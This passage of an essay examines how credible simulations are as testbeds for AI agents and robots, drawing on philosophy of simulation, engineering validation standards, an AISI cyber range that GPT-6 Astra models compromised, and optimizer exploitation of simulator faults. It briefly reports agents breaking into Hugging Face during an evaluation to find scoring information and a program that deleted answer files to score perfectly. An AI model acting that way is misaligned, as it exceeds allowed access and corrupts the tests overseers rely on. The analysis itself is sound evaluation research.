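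3. In a complex simulation the components are new, or their combination is, so nobody has tested the assembly.
4. Therefore, trust in the methods and the experts doesn't by itself justify trust in the simulation.

The argument starts with Burge's view that when a computer only carries out the mathematical steps of a proof, its results inherit whatever justification mathematics has. Symons and Alvarado reply that people don't trust even human mathematicians this way. They trust the rules of algebra, but before relying on someone's algebra they want to know whether that person makes mistakes.

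Alvarado goes further and argues that a simulation is an instrument, distinct from both the theory behind it and the experiment in which scientists use it, just as a telescope is distinct from optics and astronomy. An instrument can be faulty even if the theory behind it is perfect. Alvarado therefore accepts a simulation as a scientific instrument only if its builders followed strong theoretical principles and used properly curated data, and if empirical evidence supports its results. Without such requirements, he thinks, it becomes hard to distinguish scientists from people who consult an oracle, because both trust the keepers of something whose workings they can't see.

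Winsberg also compared simulation techniques with microscopes, but he drew the opposite conclusion from Alvarado. He had in mind microscopy as a practice, which has an excellent record, while Alvarado is thinking of an individual microscope, which may be faulty.

One reply to Alvarado is that scientists don't accept any instrument on direct comparison alone. A technician might check a new thermometer in ice water and in boiling water. When it later reads 37.4 degrees, she believes it because she knows from other thermometers how such instruments behave between those two points. A second reply is that if trust in one simulation never carried over to another, a modeller who moved the simulated microwave to the other side of the kitchen would have to test the simulation's laws of motion again.

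Symons and Alvarado can answer both replies because their view allows some grounds for trust to carry over. They want trust to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory, and a new simulation inherits the last two from earlier work, but they think this isn't enough. The argument then depends mostly on its third step, and newness is a matter of degree. A familiar kitchen with the microwave moved is hardly new, but one in which a language model controls a simulated child is new in a way that could affect every result, so it needs much more evidence of its own.

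Some of this evidence is easy to gather. Chang and colleagues ran a check with an idle robot and learned something about their own scoring code that MuJoCo's past successes could not have shown.

### Too many paths to test

A simulation can also go wrong because of ordinary programming errors. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that in large programs these errors are unusually hard to assess. Programs are full of instructions of the form "if this is true, do that". Each one doubles the number of different paths that a run might take through the program. If a program has M lines and one such branch every N lines, it has about

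2^(M/N)

paths. Symons and Horner estimate that real programs have one branch every ten lines. A 300-line program then has 2³⁰ paths, which is about a billion, and somebody who tested one per second would need 34 years. A 1,000-line program has 2¹⁰⁰, and testing them all at the same speed would take trillions of times the age of the universe. Almost all modern scientific software is longer than 50,000 lines.

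When engineers can't test everything, they test a sample. This works well for a steel beam. If it bends by 9 millimetres under 900 kilograms and by 11 under 1,100, it will bend by about 10 under 1,000. Software results can't always be interpolated this way. Suppose that a robot simulator miscalculates a contact only when the gripper is full, the door is moving and a cat is touching both. These three conditions have eight combinations, and a tester who tried only the other seven would find no error. Symons and Horner conclude that conventional statistics can't in general describe how errors are distributed over a program's paths. The only general method they know of is to test every path, which nobody can do.

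This is too strong in one respect, because random sampling can put an upper limit on a program's estimated failure rate even if its errors are clustered. If the tester picks runs at random from those the program will face in use, a long series of correct runs supports such a limit just as a long series of accident-free robot trials does. But this requires two conditions that agent testbeds rarely meet. The tester must be able to recognise a wrong answer, which is difficult when nobody has staged the accident for real. Later runs must also resemble the sampled ones, but a new agent may do things in the simulation that earlier agents never did, and so use code that the earlier runs didn't test.

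Symons and Horner also give evidence that numerical errors are common. In a 1997 study of about 15 large scientific programs, the software engineer Les Hatton found that the results had at most one significant digit. A computed temperature of 500 degrees could then mean anything from 400 to 600. The program nbody6, which simulates bodies moving under gravity in about 30,000 lines of code, has about 10,000 operations that mix numbers stored at different precisions. Removing the mixture changes the results.

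Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, replies that sciences without software face similar limits, and points to methods that don't depend on running every path. Static analysers look for errors in the code without executing it, and model checkers search a formal model of the program for violations of a rule. Horner and Symons (2014), in *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science*, agree that programmers should use these tools more. But static analysers miss errors that depend on values that appear only during a run, and model checking proves properties of a model, which may differ from the program.

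Small programs can be proved correct for all paths at once, without running each one. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and assumed that the compiler and hardware work correctly. *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) likewise argues that engineers can verify programs with high confidence and that the main difficulty is validation. That seems right for agent testbeds, because a proof that a physics engine has no programming errors would still not show that a simulated finger breaks under the same force as a real one.

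Builders can also keep the most important code small. According to Symons and Horner, typical pacemaker software has very few paths by design, because an untested path might disturb a patient's heartbeat. A testbed's physics engine is far too large for this, but the rule that decides whether a run counts as harmful may need so few branches that builders can test them all.

Durán and other computational reliabilists hold that evidence of reliability can come from outside the program. Comparing a simulator's results with real collisions with cardboard boxes would largely meet Symons and Alvarado's demand, because it tests the simulator as a whole. But it wouldn't show that each part is correct, which matters when someone uses the simulator for anything other than boxes.

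### Errors that cancel

A simulation can match its target perfectly although several of its parts are wrong. Suppose that the motors of a robot arm can push up or down with a force of 50 newtons, and that the arm weighs 20 newtons. In the simulator, the motors are too weak and the arm is too heavy:

| Force in newtons | Real arm | Simulated arm | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push of the motors | 50 | 40 | −10 |
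| Weight of the arm | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Pressing down (push + weight) | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Pressing up (push − weight) | 30 | 10 | −20 |

The engineers check the simulator by having the real arm press down on a scale. The scale shows 70 newtons, exactly as the simulator predicted. Later, someone uses the simulator to find out how hard the arm could press a person's hand against the underside of a shelf. In this task the motors have to lift the arm as well as push, so the two errors add up instead of cancelling. The simulator predicts 10 newtons, but the real force is 30. If the safety limit is 20 newtons, the simulation makes an unsafe arm look safe.

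Improving one part can also make the simulator look worse. If an engineer enters the correct figure for the motors, the simulator predicts 80 newtons and fails the downward test it used to pass. She may well decide that the new figure is wrong and remove it.

Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, argues that errors of this kind are a normal result of tuning, in which modellers adjust uncertain numbers until the whole simulation behaves well. Climate models, for example, can't follow the formation of individual clouds, so they contain simplified cloud schemes, which typically have more than two dozen adjustable numbers, most with no clear physical meaning. Modellers judge a number that controls moisture uptake by its effect on large-scale results such as cloud cover in the tropics. Every model contains mistakes and gaps, and tuning makes them compensate for one another,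 so the best value for one model may be bad for another.

In 2010 Lenhard and Winsberg drew a more radical conclusion, that scientists can't work out how much each part of a climate model contributes to its successes and failures. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin 2023) sets out their argument and disputes it. Lenhard and Winsberg argued that the parts of a model influence each other throughout a run, that programmers add improvised fixes which suit only the current version, and that later parts come to depend on those fixes. They pointed to large projects that compared climate models hoping to trace errors to particular parts, but repeatedly had to postpone this goal. Their argument is consistent with Winsberg's earlier view, which gave techniques credit for the results of the simulations that contain them but never claimed that a good result shows each part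 to be accurate.

O'Loughlin replies that scientists do trace errors. When a model at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research gave surface temperatures too high after a change in its emissions data, the researchers ran it almost 300 times in different configurations and found that the main cause was the part that produces clouds. If Lenhard and Winsberg objected that nobody had measured exactly how much of the error was due to the clouds, they would be setting a standard that no diagnosis could meet, and their appeal to the comparison projects would be pointless. O'Loughlin also suggests that modellers compile a shared list of known errors and their typical symptoms. Robot simulators could use such a list too, starting with the contact artifacts that MuJoCo's developers already acknowledge.

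Errors in the arithmetic can also hide errors in the physics, so engineering guides recommend checking the program before comparing its results with the world. In *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*, Kadowaki (2022) doubts that anyone can fully separate these two checks in a complex simulation, or always needs to. Kadowaki studied two decades of galaxy simulations and argues that a suitable collection of programs can support conclusions that no single program could. As with any robustness analysis, this works only if the programs don't share the same error.

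The argument from cancelling errors is especially important for falsifications, because modellers often add them to offset another error. Suppose mugs slowly creep out of a simulated gripper because of the relaxed contact law. A developer can raise the friction until they stay put, but the new value partly corrects for the contact law, and it may be wrong for how far a mug slides when the arm knocks it across a table. Artificial viscosity transfers more reliably to other simulations, because its success depends on the conservation laws rather than on a number tuned for one simulator. A good record should therefore count for more when the technique worked without retuning.

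Varied tests are the best protection against errors that cancel. If the engineers had also measured the arm pressing upwards, they would have had two equations, push + weight = 70 and push − weight = 30, which both hold only if the push is 50 and the weight is 20. A force gauge fixed under the shelf could take the upward measurement without putting anyone's hand at risk. A cloud scheme with two dozen adjustable numbers needs far more measurements, and some of them may be impossible to get.

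## The view that a simulation need only be adequate for a stated purpose

The simulated robot arm with weak motors and a heavy body predicted the force of pressing down exactly, but was badly wrong about the force of pressing up. An engineer could use it to choose a table that will bear the arm's full downward push, but not to find out whether the arm could crush a hand against the underside of a shelf. The simulator's credibility therefore depends on what it is used for. The philosopher Wendy Parker has developed this point into a general account of how to judge models, and engineering standards for simulation rest on much the same idea.

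### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, agrees with Oreskes and colleagues that past success doesn't guarantee future success. But she thinks even "confirming" a model is usually the wrong aim, because modellers know from the start that parts of it are false. People who believe a model is confirmed in general may trust results that its simplifications have distorted. She proposes testing the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

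"Adequate" can mean two things here. A model is adequate on one occasion if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. A climate scientist may correctly conclude that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, even though the same method would often mislead her about other changes in the climate. Safety testers need more than this, because a single correct verdict may be luck. Parker's stronger sense concerns a type of use:

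A model is adequate for a purpose in a given context if people who use it in that context are very likely to achieve that purpose.

How likely a model must be to serve its purpose depends on how much is at stake. Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. The model is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it with their usual method, will nearly always be right about whether the water will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours.

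The context includes the users, their method and the circumstances as well as the target. Equations may be very accurate but too complicated for their users to learn anything from. A simplification may be harmless with one method of estimating the starting conditions but ruinous with another whose typical errors it amplifies. If Chang and colleagues deleted the sentence telling the models that the home is real, the physics of their kitchen scenes would stay the same, but the testbed might no longer be adequate for measuring how the models treat babies.

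Evidence of adequacy can come from how the modellers built the model, from tests of its components, or from tests of the whole. Direct tests use a sample of the cases that matter, but they are often impossible. Parker mentions a model of how radioactive material would spread from a local nuclear reactor, where a direct test would mean waiting for a breach. An indirect test might compare the model with the spread of other materials at other sites. If those sites are flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results there are only weak evidence that the model is adequate for the reactor.

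Parker also describes a model that Dutch researchers used to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. They checked whether it correctly showed past lake levels rising above or falling below the point where serious damage begins, and whether changes to the simulated dikes had effects that experts found plausible. They also needed it to run fast enough to compare many policies. They concluded that the model was fit for purpose, but Parker notes that they didn't explain why these checks together were enough. She leaves this open as a general problem.

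Judging models by purpose can change which ones scientists use. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes how climate scientists excluded some recent models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming, but still used them to estimate some other variables. If the scientists had given each model a single overall grade, they would have had to keep or drop it for everything.

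The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that this standard is too demanding, since nobody can show that a climate model will predict warming decades ahead to within a stated margin. He would require only that models reveal real possibilities, meaning roughly outcomes we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one. People who cannot establish that a model is adequate for the purpose they care about most should look for a related purpose that it does serve. This advice is useful for agent testing, because the kitchen scenes may be adequate for finding ways a robot could hurt a baby long before they are adequate for estimating how often it would.

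Another worry is that the account gives too little weight to accurate representation. Parker accepts that accuracy is valuable for many purposes. But she also allows that a model may be adequate because its errors reliably cancel in the cases that matter, which makes her more tolerant than Symons and Alvarado. By her test, the faulty arm simulator is adequate for pressing down, provided nobody changes the motors.

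### When a pass counts as evidence

In an earlier paper, *Computer Simulation through an Error-Statistical Lens* (2008), Parker asked when a simulation's result is good evidence for a claim about the world. She drew on the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, who holds that a hypothesis gains support only from a severe test, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. A result e is good evidence for a hypothesis H if

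1. e agrees with H, and
2. the test would very probably have produced a result that agrees less well with H, if H were false.

Suppose H is "this robot will not burn anyone" and the result is 1,000 simulated runs without a burn. The result agrees with H. But the simulator that Chang and colleagues used does not model heat, so it would have recorded no burns however dangerous the robot was. The second condition therefore fails completely, and more runs would not help. If H is instead "this robot will not shut the door on a cat", the simulator could have produced evidence against H, and with GPT-6 Astra it did.

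The same reasoning applies to checks on the simulator itself. Engineers might close a real microwave door on 20 objects and find that the simulator predicted contact correctly every time. A simulator that is right in only 80% of such cases would pass this check with a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so the check is severe against a simulator that bad. One that is right 99% of the time would pass with a probability of 82%, so the check barely distinguishes 99% accuracy from perfect accuracy. These probabilities assume that the objects are a fair sample. If the engineers put every object in the middle of the doorway, almost any simulator would get all 20 right.

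This also matters for Winsberg's appeal to track records. Even many successes add little credibility if a poor technique would also have succeeded in those cases. Artificial viscosity's track record is stronger evidence, because a wrong scheme gives a visibly wrong pressure behind the shock.

A testbed can provide strong evidence for one verdict but weak evidence for the opposite one. For example, a simulated cat might never move. If the robot hits it, the robot will probably hit real cats too, since they are harder to avoid. If the robot avoids it, that is little evidence that the robot would avoid a real cat that jumps towards the microwave. Testers therefore need to assess the credibility of passes and failures separately.

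### How engineers assess credibility

Engineers reached a similar position mostly independently of philosophers. In *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2013), a standard introduction, Robert Sargent writes that modellers should build a model for a specific purpose and judge its validity for that purpose. If the model has to answer several questions, they should judge its validity separately for each. He calls rejecting a valid model the model builder's risk, because it wastes the builder's work. Accepting an invalid model is the model user's risk, and in safety testing this error produces false clearances.

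The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* is an example of the user's risk. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which they normally used for small debris such as bits of ice. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the tests on which the program was based. Crater predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles' thickness, but the engineers discounted this because the program had overestimated the damage in those tests. *Columbia* broke up on re-entry and its seven crew members died. The fatal hole was probably in the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material from the tiles.

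In 2008, NASA issued NASA-STD-7009, a standard for models and simulations, which it revised as 7009B in 2024. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for medical devices, in 2018. The details differ, but an assessor follows roughly the same steps under both. Suppose a company wants to know whether its kitchen robot will injure cats.

The company first writes down the question and the context of use. A usable statement might read: "The simulation will estimate how often version 3 of the robot touches a cat with the door of a countertop microwave, in a lit kitchen, at the factory speed setting. We will combine the estimate with 500 supervised trials on a padded dummy to decide whether to sell the robot to homes with cats." The statement doesn't cover burns, dogs or version 4, so the assessment can't support claims about them.

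Next come the consequence of a wrong answer and the degree to which the decision leans on the simulation. V&V 40 combines these two into what it calls model risk, and NASA uses a similar grid. The same simulator can carry very different risks:

| Decision | If the simulation is wrong | How far the decision leans on it |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two control programs to develop further | The company loses a few weeks | Almost entirely |
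| Which scenes to stage first with a dummy | Testers find some hazards late | Partly |
| Whether to sell to homes with cats, after a year of supervised trials | The robot injures cats | Slightly |
| Whether to sell to homes with cats, without any trials | The robot injures cats | Entirely |

The last decision needs by far the most evidence. *Assessing Computational Model Credibility Using a Risk-Based Framework* (Morrison et al., 2019) gives a medical example in which a simulation predicts how a pump damages blood cells. The simulation needs stronger evidence if the pump is to support a failing heart over a long period than if it only has to work for a few hours during surgery.

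The company then verifies the simulation by looking for programming errors and checking whether the results depend on the size of the time step. Say the simulated door stops 12 millimetres from the cat with steps of two milliseconds, 11 with steps of one millisecond and 10.5 with steps of half a millisecond. The change halves each time, so the results are converging on 10 millimetres, and the coarsest setting made the robot look slightly safer than it is. V&V 40 also covers use error, such as an operator loading the wrong file.

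To validate the simulation, the company compares it with something real. It should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, for example that the predicted stopping distance must be within 5 millimetres in 95% of trials. It then has to say how well the comparison fits the context of use. A padded dummy reasonably represents a cat's size and softness, but it doesn't run away or jump. V&V 40 treats this relevance separately from how closely the results match. The Crater engineers had a comparison with real impacts, but it covered the wrong size of debris.

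The result also needs a statement of uncertainty, because the predicted gap alone does not show how likely the door is to touch the cat. Suppose that errors in locating the cat have a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, errors in the hinge's friction contribute 3, and the remaining numerical error contributes 1. If these errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(4² + 3² + 1²), or about 5.1 millimetres. If the predicted gap is 10 millimetres and the errors follow a bell curve, the door has about a one-in-forty chance of touching the cat.

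Finally, people who didn't build the simulation review the evidence, and the decision-maker sees the weak points along with the result. NASA has assessors grade a simulation from 0 to 4 on factors including the origin of its data, verification, validation and uncertainty. They also grade its history of use, so NASA gives a track record some weight, as Winsberg would. But they report that grade alongside the others, so a reader can see when a much-used simulation has had little validation.

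Parts of this procedure have become law for automated driving. Since 2022, the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has governed the approval of fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer that relies on virtual tests must show what its simulation can do, how accurate it is, how sound its data and algorithms are, what skill its users need, and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, contains similar rules for systems that steer and brake while the driver stays responsible. The manufacturer must verify and validate the simulation, describe its scope, and characterise its uncertainty, and an approval authority or its technical service examines the evidence.

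Following every step in these standards doesn't guarantee that a simulation is right. People still choose the tolerance and decide whether a dummy is enough like a cat, and two competent assessors could disagree.

### Proposals for testing AI agents

These procedures fit AI agents imperfectly. The FDA's 2023 guidance, which builds on V&V 40, covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms and excludes purely data-driven ones such as neural networks. It would therefore exclude a learned world model that simulates a kitchen by generating video. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance that applies similar steps to AI models in drug development, again starting by defining the question and the context of use. But it covers AI that supplies evidence for a decision, whereas an agent testbed evaluates the AI itself.

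Singh and colleagues try to cover agents of all kinds with one framework. They describe a sandbox, their word for a bounded and monitored test environment, by eight components:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

U is the system under test, E is the model of its environment, and B is the boundary around the experiment. C is the set of inputs the experimenter can vary, M the monitors, I the means of intervening, A the records kept after the test, and R the risks that remain. In the example of a warehouse robot, a real gripper handles a real load while the warehouse around it is simulated. The monitors record the force of each contact, and a relay stops the robot if the force exceeds a limit. The test does not cover contact with people, so that risk is included in R.

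Their main rule says that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it needs:

strength of claim ≤ min(strength of each necessary kind of evidence)

Singh and colleagues distinguish fifteen kinds of evidence. Under their rule, a claim is only as well supported as the weakest kind of evidence it needs. Suppose a claim needs four kinds, each graded from 0 to 4, and three get a 4 and one gets a 0. The average is 3, but under the rule the claim has no support. Singh and colleagues give the example of a missing calibration file, which can leave a complete record of forces unable to support any claim about safe contact. The rule suits safety tests because failures tend to come from things nobody checked. It is stricter than computational reliabilism, which sets no such limit. But somebody still has to decide which kinds of evidence a claim needs, and a developer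 with a commercial interest may leave out one that would weaken its claim.

Researchers faced this problem earlier with industrial control systems, which run facilities such as power stations and water treatment plants, because a security test on a live plant could shut it down. For *Design Considerations for Building Credible Security Testbeds* (2019), Ani, Watson and colleagues reviewed 41 articles on such testbeds and held a three-hour workshop with 16 people from universities and policy-making. They concluded that a testbed's credibility depends on the experimenters' expertise, the objectives, how it is implemented, how much of a real plant it includes, its operating characteristics and the methods for evaluating it. They also stress that a setup can be valid for one objective and not for another.

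This study is weaker evidence than its list of factors suggests. Ani and colleagues treat credibility as partly a matter of what observers believe. Their literature review and workshop can show what makes experts trust a testbed, but not whether testbeds with these features give more accurate answers.

### A worked example: the Zero Energy range

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute began building its own networks because public hacking puzzles were too simple and unrealistic to test advanced AI systems and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

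AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states the purpose as testing whether models can, without help, find and use a route into a well-designed company network where nobody has deliberately left one open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the successes at all 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and all 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had spent five months building the range.

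In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) lists the institute's caveats. Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. The builders had switched off one Windows protection because it worked badly with the range's virtual machines, and the systems lacked recent security updates. A setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.

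It would be too simple to call the range easier than reality, because some of its features make it harder. The network followed many good security practices and had none of the neglected old equipment that most companies have. It had no employees whom an attacker might deceive. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations use, and this could help or hinder an attacker. So the conclusions need separate judgements:

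| Conclusion | Is the range adequate for it? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra can take over this network without human help | Yes |
| Both Astra models are far better at this task than GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, if all three had the same starting access |
| They could have done it from the intended starting point | No, because of the setup error |
| They could take over a company with an alert security team | No, because nobody was defending |
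| A given share of real companies would fall to them | No, because one network isn't a sample of companies |
| Members of the public can do this with the released models | No, because the safeguards were off |

The evidence for the first conclusion is strong. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 show with 95% confidence that the success rate on this range is above about 78%. For GPT-6 Astra, leaving out the runs that didn't finish is harmless if they crashed for technical reasons, but would inflate the success rate if the model used up its budget.

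The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is informative because the models' results differed. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed, it would probably also have failed from the intended starting point. But its failure doesn't show that an ordinary company with old equipment is safe from it, and AISI points out that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve any model's results.

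The setup error was a failure of verification, since the range didn't match its own design, and AISI could correct it and repeat the runs. The absence of defenders, however, limits what the range represents even when it works as designed. A separate test suggests that this limit matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, found GPT-6 Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting weaknesses, with average success of 100% against 85%. The two were practically equal at evading defences, at 52% and 51%. Without an active security team in the range, a model's skill at evasion has much less effect on the result.

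AISI says its results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. A model can reach this level either by developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or by planning and carrying out a complete new attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. A test on a single simulated network provides little evidence about the first criterion, which concerns many real systems. It comes much closer to testing the second, although the models were given part of their access and one of the protections was switched off. Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra produced no successful attacks on what Irregular calls "fully hardened" targets. The two findings need not conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Anyone who uses the term in a context of use should list the protections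 it includes.

How much these gaps matter depends on the decision being made. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their risks. Imperfect evidence is enough for that advice, because if the range turns out to have exaggerated the danger, the organisations will only have done some unnecessary work. A company that wanted to cut its security team because GPT-5.6 Sol had failed would need far better evidence than this range can give.

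### Can a purpose be written to fit the simulator?

A critic might say that Parker's account makes credibility too easy to claim, because any simulator is adequate for some purpose, even if only for predicting its own output. A developer who finds that a simulator models boxes well but people badly could declare that its purpose is to test box handling, pass every credibility check, and then advertise a robot as "validated in simulation".

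The reply is that the decision should determine the simulation's purpose. For this reason, V&V 40 has assessors start from a question about the real device. If the decision is whether to sell the robot to families, the developer can limit the simulation's purpose to boxes, but the simulation then supports permission only for that purpose. Someone must answer the rest of the question with other evidence or acknowledge that it remains unanswered.

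Judging a simulation against a stated purpose works when the person who states the purpose also makes the decision based on the results, or at least answers to whoever does. It works less well when the testbed passes to other people. Wallis makes a related point about scientific data in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, using a case from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor guide when some people produce data and others use them. Public benchmarks for AI agents are often built by one group and used by others. A research group may build a simulated kitchen to compare models, a manufacturer may quote the score in a brochure, and a family may assume the score applies to their own kitchen.

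Regulators can reduce the problem by writing the question themselves, or by requiring developers to register the question and the result that would count as failure before the test. Testers can also publish a list of the conclusions their result doesn't support, as AISI did. A newspaper may still shorten "a simulated network without active defenders" to "a company network", but careful readers can check the headline against the stated question and limits.

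### Where the three views part

Winsberg assigns credibility to techniques, Symons and Alvarado to individual simulations, and Parker to a simulation in a particular use. They would therefore differ on whether a kitchen simulator's excellent record on cardboard boxes is a reason to trust its predictions about a cat. Winsberg would say it is. Symons and Alvarado would ask whether the record came from this simulator or only from others built the same way. Parker would ask how a cat differs from a box for the question at hand, and whether the tests on boxes would have exposed an error that matters for cats. They also disagree about parts of a simulation that are known to be false. Winsberg accepts a falsification that has worked systematically in many simulations, while Symons and Alvarado want evidence that it works in this one. Parker can accept it even if it only cancels another error, as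 long as it does so reliably in the intended use. The disagreement matters most when a developer puts a new agent into an old testbed. The techniques and the simulator are the same, but on Parker's account the context of use has changed, so someone has to show again that the testbed is adequate.

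## Whether an inaccurate component stays harmless when an agent searches for its faults

Physicists have used artificial viscosity, a deliberately false term, in simulations of shock waves since the late 1940s. The simulated gas follows the equations, and nothing in the simulation searches for ways to exploit the false term. A program that trains an agent in a simulator, by contrast, tries many behaviours and keeps the ones that score well. A behaviour can score well either because it is good or because the simulator models it inaccurately. The program can't distinguish the two, so it pushes the agent towards exploiting the simulator's faults as readily as towards real skill.

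The relaxed contact law can let force act across an empty gap of about a millimetre. An engineer who programs a gripper by hand will probably never notice. But the gap grows with sliding speed, so a training program that tries millions of movements might settle on one in which the fingers sweep quickly past a mug and shift it without touching it, which would not move a real mug. Some of the contact law's good record comes from legged robots trained in simulation, but much of the rest comes from uses in which nothing was searching for its faults.

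### Picking the best of a thousand

Chance alone can produce part of this effect. Suppose a developer has 1,000 policies that would each score 60 points in a real kitchen. The simulator adds a random error to each score, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer picks the policy with the highest simulated score, that score will be about 76 on average, but the policy will still score 60 in the real kitchen.

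*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways to calculate how far the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution is expected to lie above the average. For 1,000 draws, the distance is about 3.24 standard deviations, or about 16 points if the standard deviation is 5 points.

| Equally good policies compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
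| 2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 |
| 1,000,000 | about 24 |

Choosing the highest-scoring policy creates a bias even though this simulator's errors average out to zero, since the winner scored highest only because its own error was so favourable. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens whenever people pick the option with the highest estimated value. Choosing this way also lets through policies that should fail. If the pass mark is 70, a single policy that deserves 60 passes about 2% of the time. Among 1,000 such policies about 23 pass, so a developer who submits the highest-scoring one is practically certain to pass.

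The overestimate is largest when the policies are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their own figures that it shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. If the policies' real quality also varied, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner would usually be a good policy and the overestimate would fall to about 7 points. Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. But the right adjustment depends on the size of the simulator's errors, which nobody knows for accidents that can't be staged.

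The top row of the table shows what changes when the simulator is used only for testing. If a developer trained one policy elsewhere and tests it once, the simulator's error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, because nothing has selected for errors that raise it. The score may still be 5 or 10 points out, and a simulator that is too lenient in general will overrate every policy.

A developer can easily lose this advantage by testing an agent, revising it and testing it again, because that is also a form of selection. Keeping the best of 20 equally good versions inflates the winner's score by about 9 points if their errors are independent. Repeating the winner's test helps only if the error came from having too few runs. If it came from the simulator's physics, the same error will recur. A second simulator helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first's. If the two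 simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner of the 1,000 will still score about 8 points too high in the second.

A simulator fault probably does more harm during training than the table suggests. The 1,000 policies had random errors, whereas each training step changes the policy in whatever direction raises its simulated score, which may make it rely more and more on the fault.

### What searches have found

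*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy the best-scoring designs with random changes. In one experiment, Karl Sims was evolving simulated creatures that swim. His program calculated their motion step by step with a simple method that accumulated errors during fast movement, and some creatures evolved to swim at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts. Others, bred for jumping, threw themselves into the air by knocking two of their own corners together to trigger a collision error.

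In later work on soft robots, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures made of fewer cells. The search produced creatures of only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between steps. The program corrected this by pushing them upwards, which gave them free energy that let them drift along. These cases involve numerical integration and contact, two of the longest-established techniques in robot simulation.

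A third case involved a numerical overflow, as did the loss of Ariane 5. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost at once got solutions with nearly perfect scores. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the program sometimes recorded it as zero. The simulator therefore showed a gentle landing when a real one would have been disastrous.

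Fixing one fault doesn't always stop a search from finding another. A team searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got one in which every atom sat at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, and the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law.

Lehman and colleagues gathered these stories by asking for them, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. It probably also favours absurd results, because people notice a creature that flies off like a grasshopper more readily than a grip that looks good but depends on a false force acting over a millimetre.

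A search can exploit the scoring rule as well as the physics. In an experiment on automatic program repair, one candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave it and the other candidates perfect scores. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the evaluation was scored. An agent that can search like this during a run may find a testbed's faults even if nobody trained or selected it in that testbed.

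### Learned simulators

The same problem is more severe in learned world models, because they have no explicit physical laws to constrain their predictions outside their training data. Joyjeet Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a neural network that simulates ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network predicts the robot's next state from its last 32 states and commands, so a policy can learn to walk using only these predictions. Singh rebuilt the network, trained three copies on recordings of the robot walking, trained a policy inside each copy, and ran the policies in a separate MuJoCo model of the robot.

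Inside the learned simulators, these policies earned total rewards of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the original developers' network. In MuJoCo they fell in every episode, while the policy with the 2.1 reward fell in only 10%. A large part of the reason is that the recordings contain 10,000 moments of walking and no falls, so the networks had no examples of what a fall looks like. Inside the learned simulators, the policies that always fell in MuJoCo fell in at most 0.2% of episodes.

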